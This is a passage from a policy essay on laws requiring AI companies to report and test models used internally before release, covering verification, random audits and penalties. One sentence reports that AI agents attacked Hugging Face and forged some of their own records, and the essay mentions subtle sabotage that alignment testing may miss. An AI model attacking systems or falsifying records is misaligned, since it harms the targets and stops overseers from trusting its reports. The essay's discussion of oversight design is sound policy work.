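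Ball also has more general doubts about acting early. He told Robert Wiblin, in an interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that society might lock itself into a bad arrangement while trying to avoid one, and that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". But a government cannot react to internal use it never hears about. Ball sees this difficulty himself. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports his view that companies will increasingly make the most important decisions before release, when rules that start with deployment do not apply. His arguments make a strong case against approval requirements and a fairly good one for reporting requirements.

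A law could also require companies to test their own models before using them internally. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, for 24 hours before wide internal use. If every covered company had to run a similar test and keep the results, the wait would be about a day instead of up to 30 days, and officials could later see what the company knew when it began using the model. A day may be too short to find subtle sabotage, but the company could keep testing after internal use began.

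### How little a narrow report may reveal

A duty can avoid most of the objections and still leave officials with too little information to act on. Kwon and Casper complain that the California and New York laws give officials no independent way to check a developer's account. Incident reports describe failures but not the ordinary use that came before them. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report.

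Kwon and Casper point out that a model that a company retrains daily may become far more capable between two reports, even if no single change is large enough to report. A model that improved by 3% a week would be about 47% better after 13 weeks, and a rule that covered only single improvements of 5% or more would cover none of that gain. A legislature can fix this by requiring the company to compare its current model with the one in its last report.

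False or incomplete reports are harder to deal with. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a written record that officials can later use against them. This is less reassuring when the report is confidential, because the employees, journalists and rivals who might notice a contradiction cannot read it.

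The fifth clause of the narrow duty, which lets officials request records, is meant to fill that gap. If officials chose a quarter of all reports at random and checked them against the records, a company that filed four reports a year would have about a 68% chance of at least one check. With ten such companies, officials would make about ten checks a year, which a small office could manage if its staff understood the tests. But the records may be wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face forged some of their records, so officials would sometimes need an outside auditor with access to the company's systems.

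Kwon and Casper also want stronger penalties, such as fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company shows that its internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent that use. A release ban would put pressure on most developers without stopping their research, but it would not affect a company that never planned to release its model. Personal liability would apply to that company's executives, but it would also frighten cautious researchers unless the law limited it to deliberate lies by senior managers.

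These penalties work only if someone discovers the lie, and Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source of that information. A legislature that copies SB 53 should therefore restore whistleblower protections for contractors, since some contractors test models or have access to them.

More checking also means officials see more secrets. The state could limit this by having officials read test records at the developer's office and take away only a note of whether the reported number was right.
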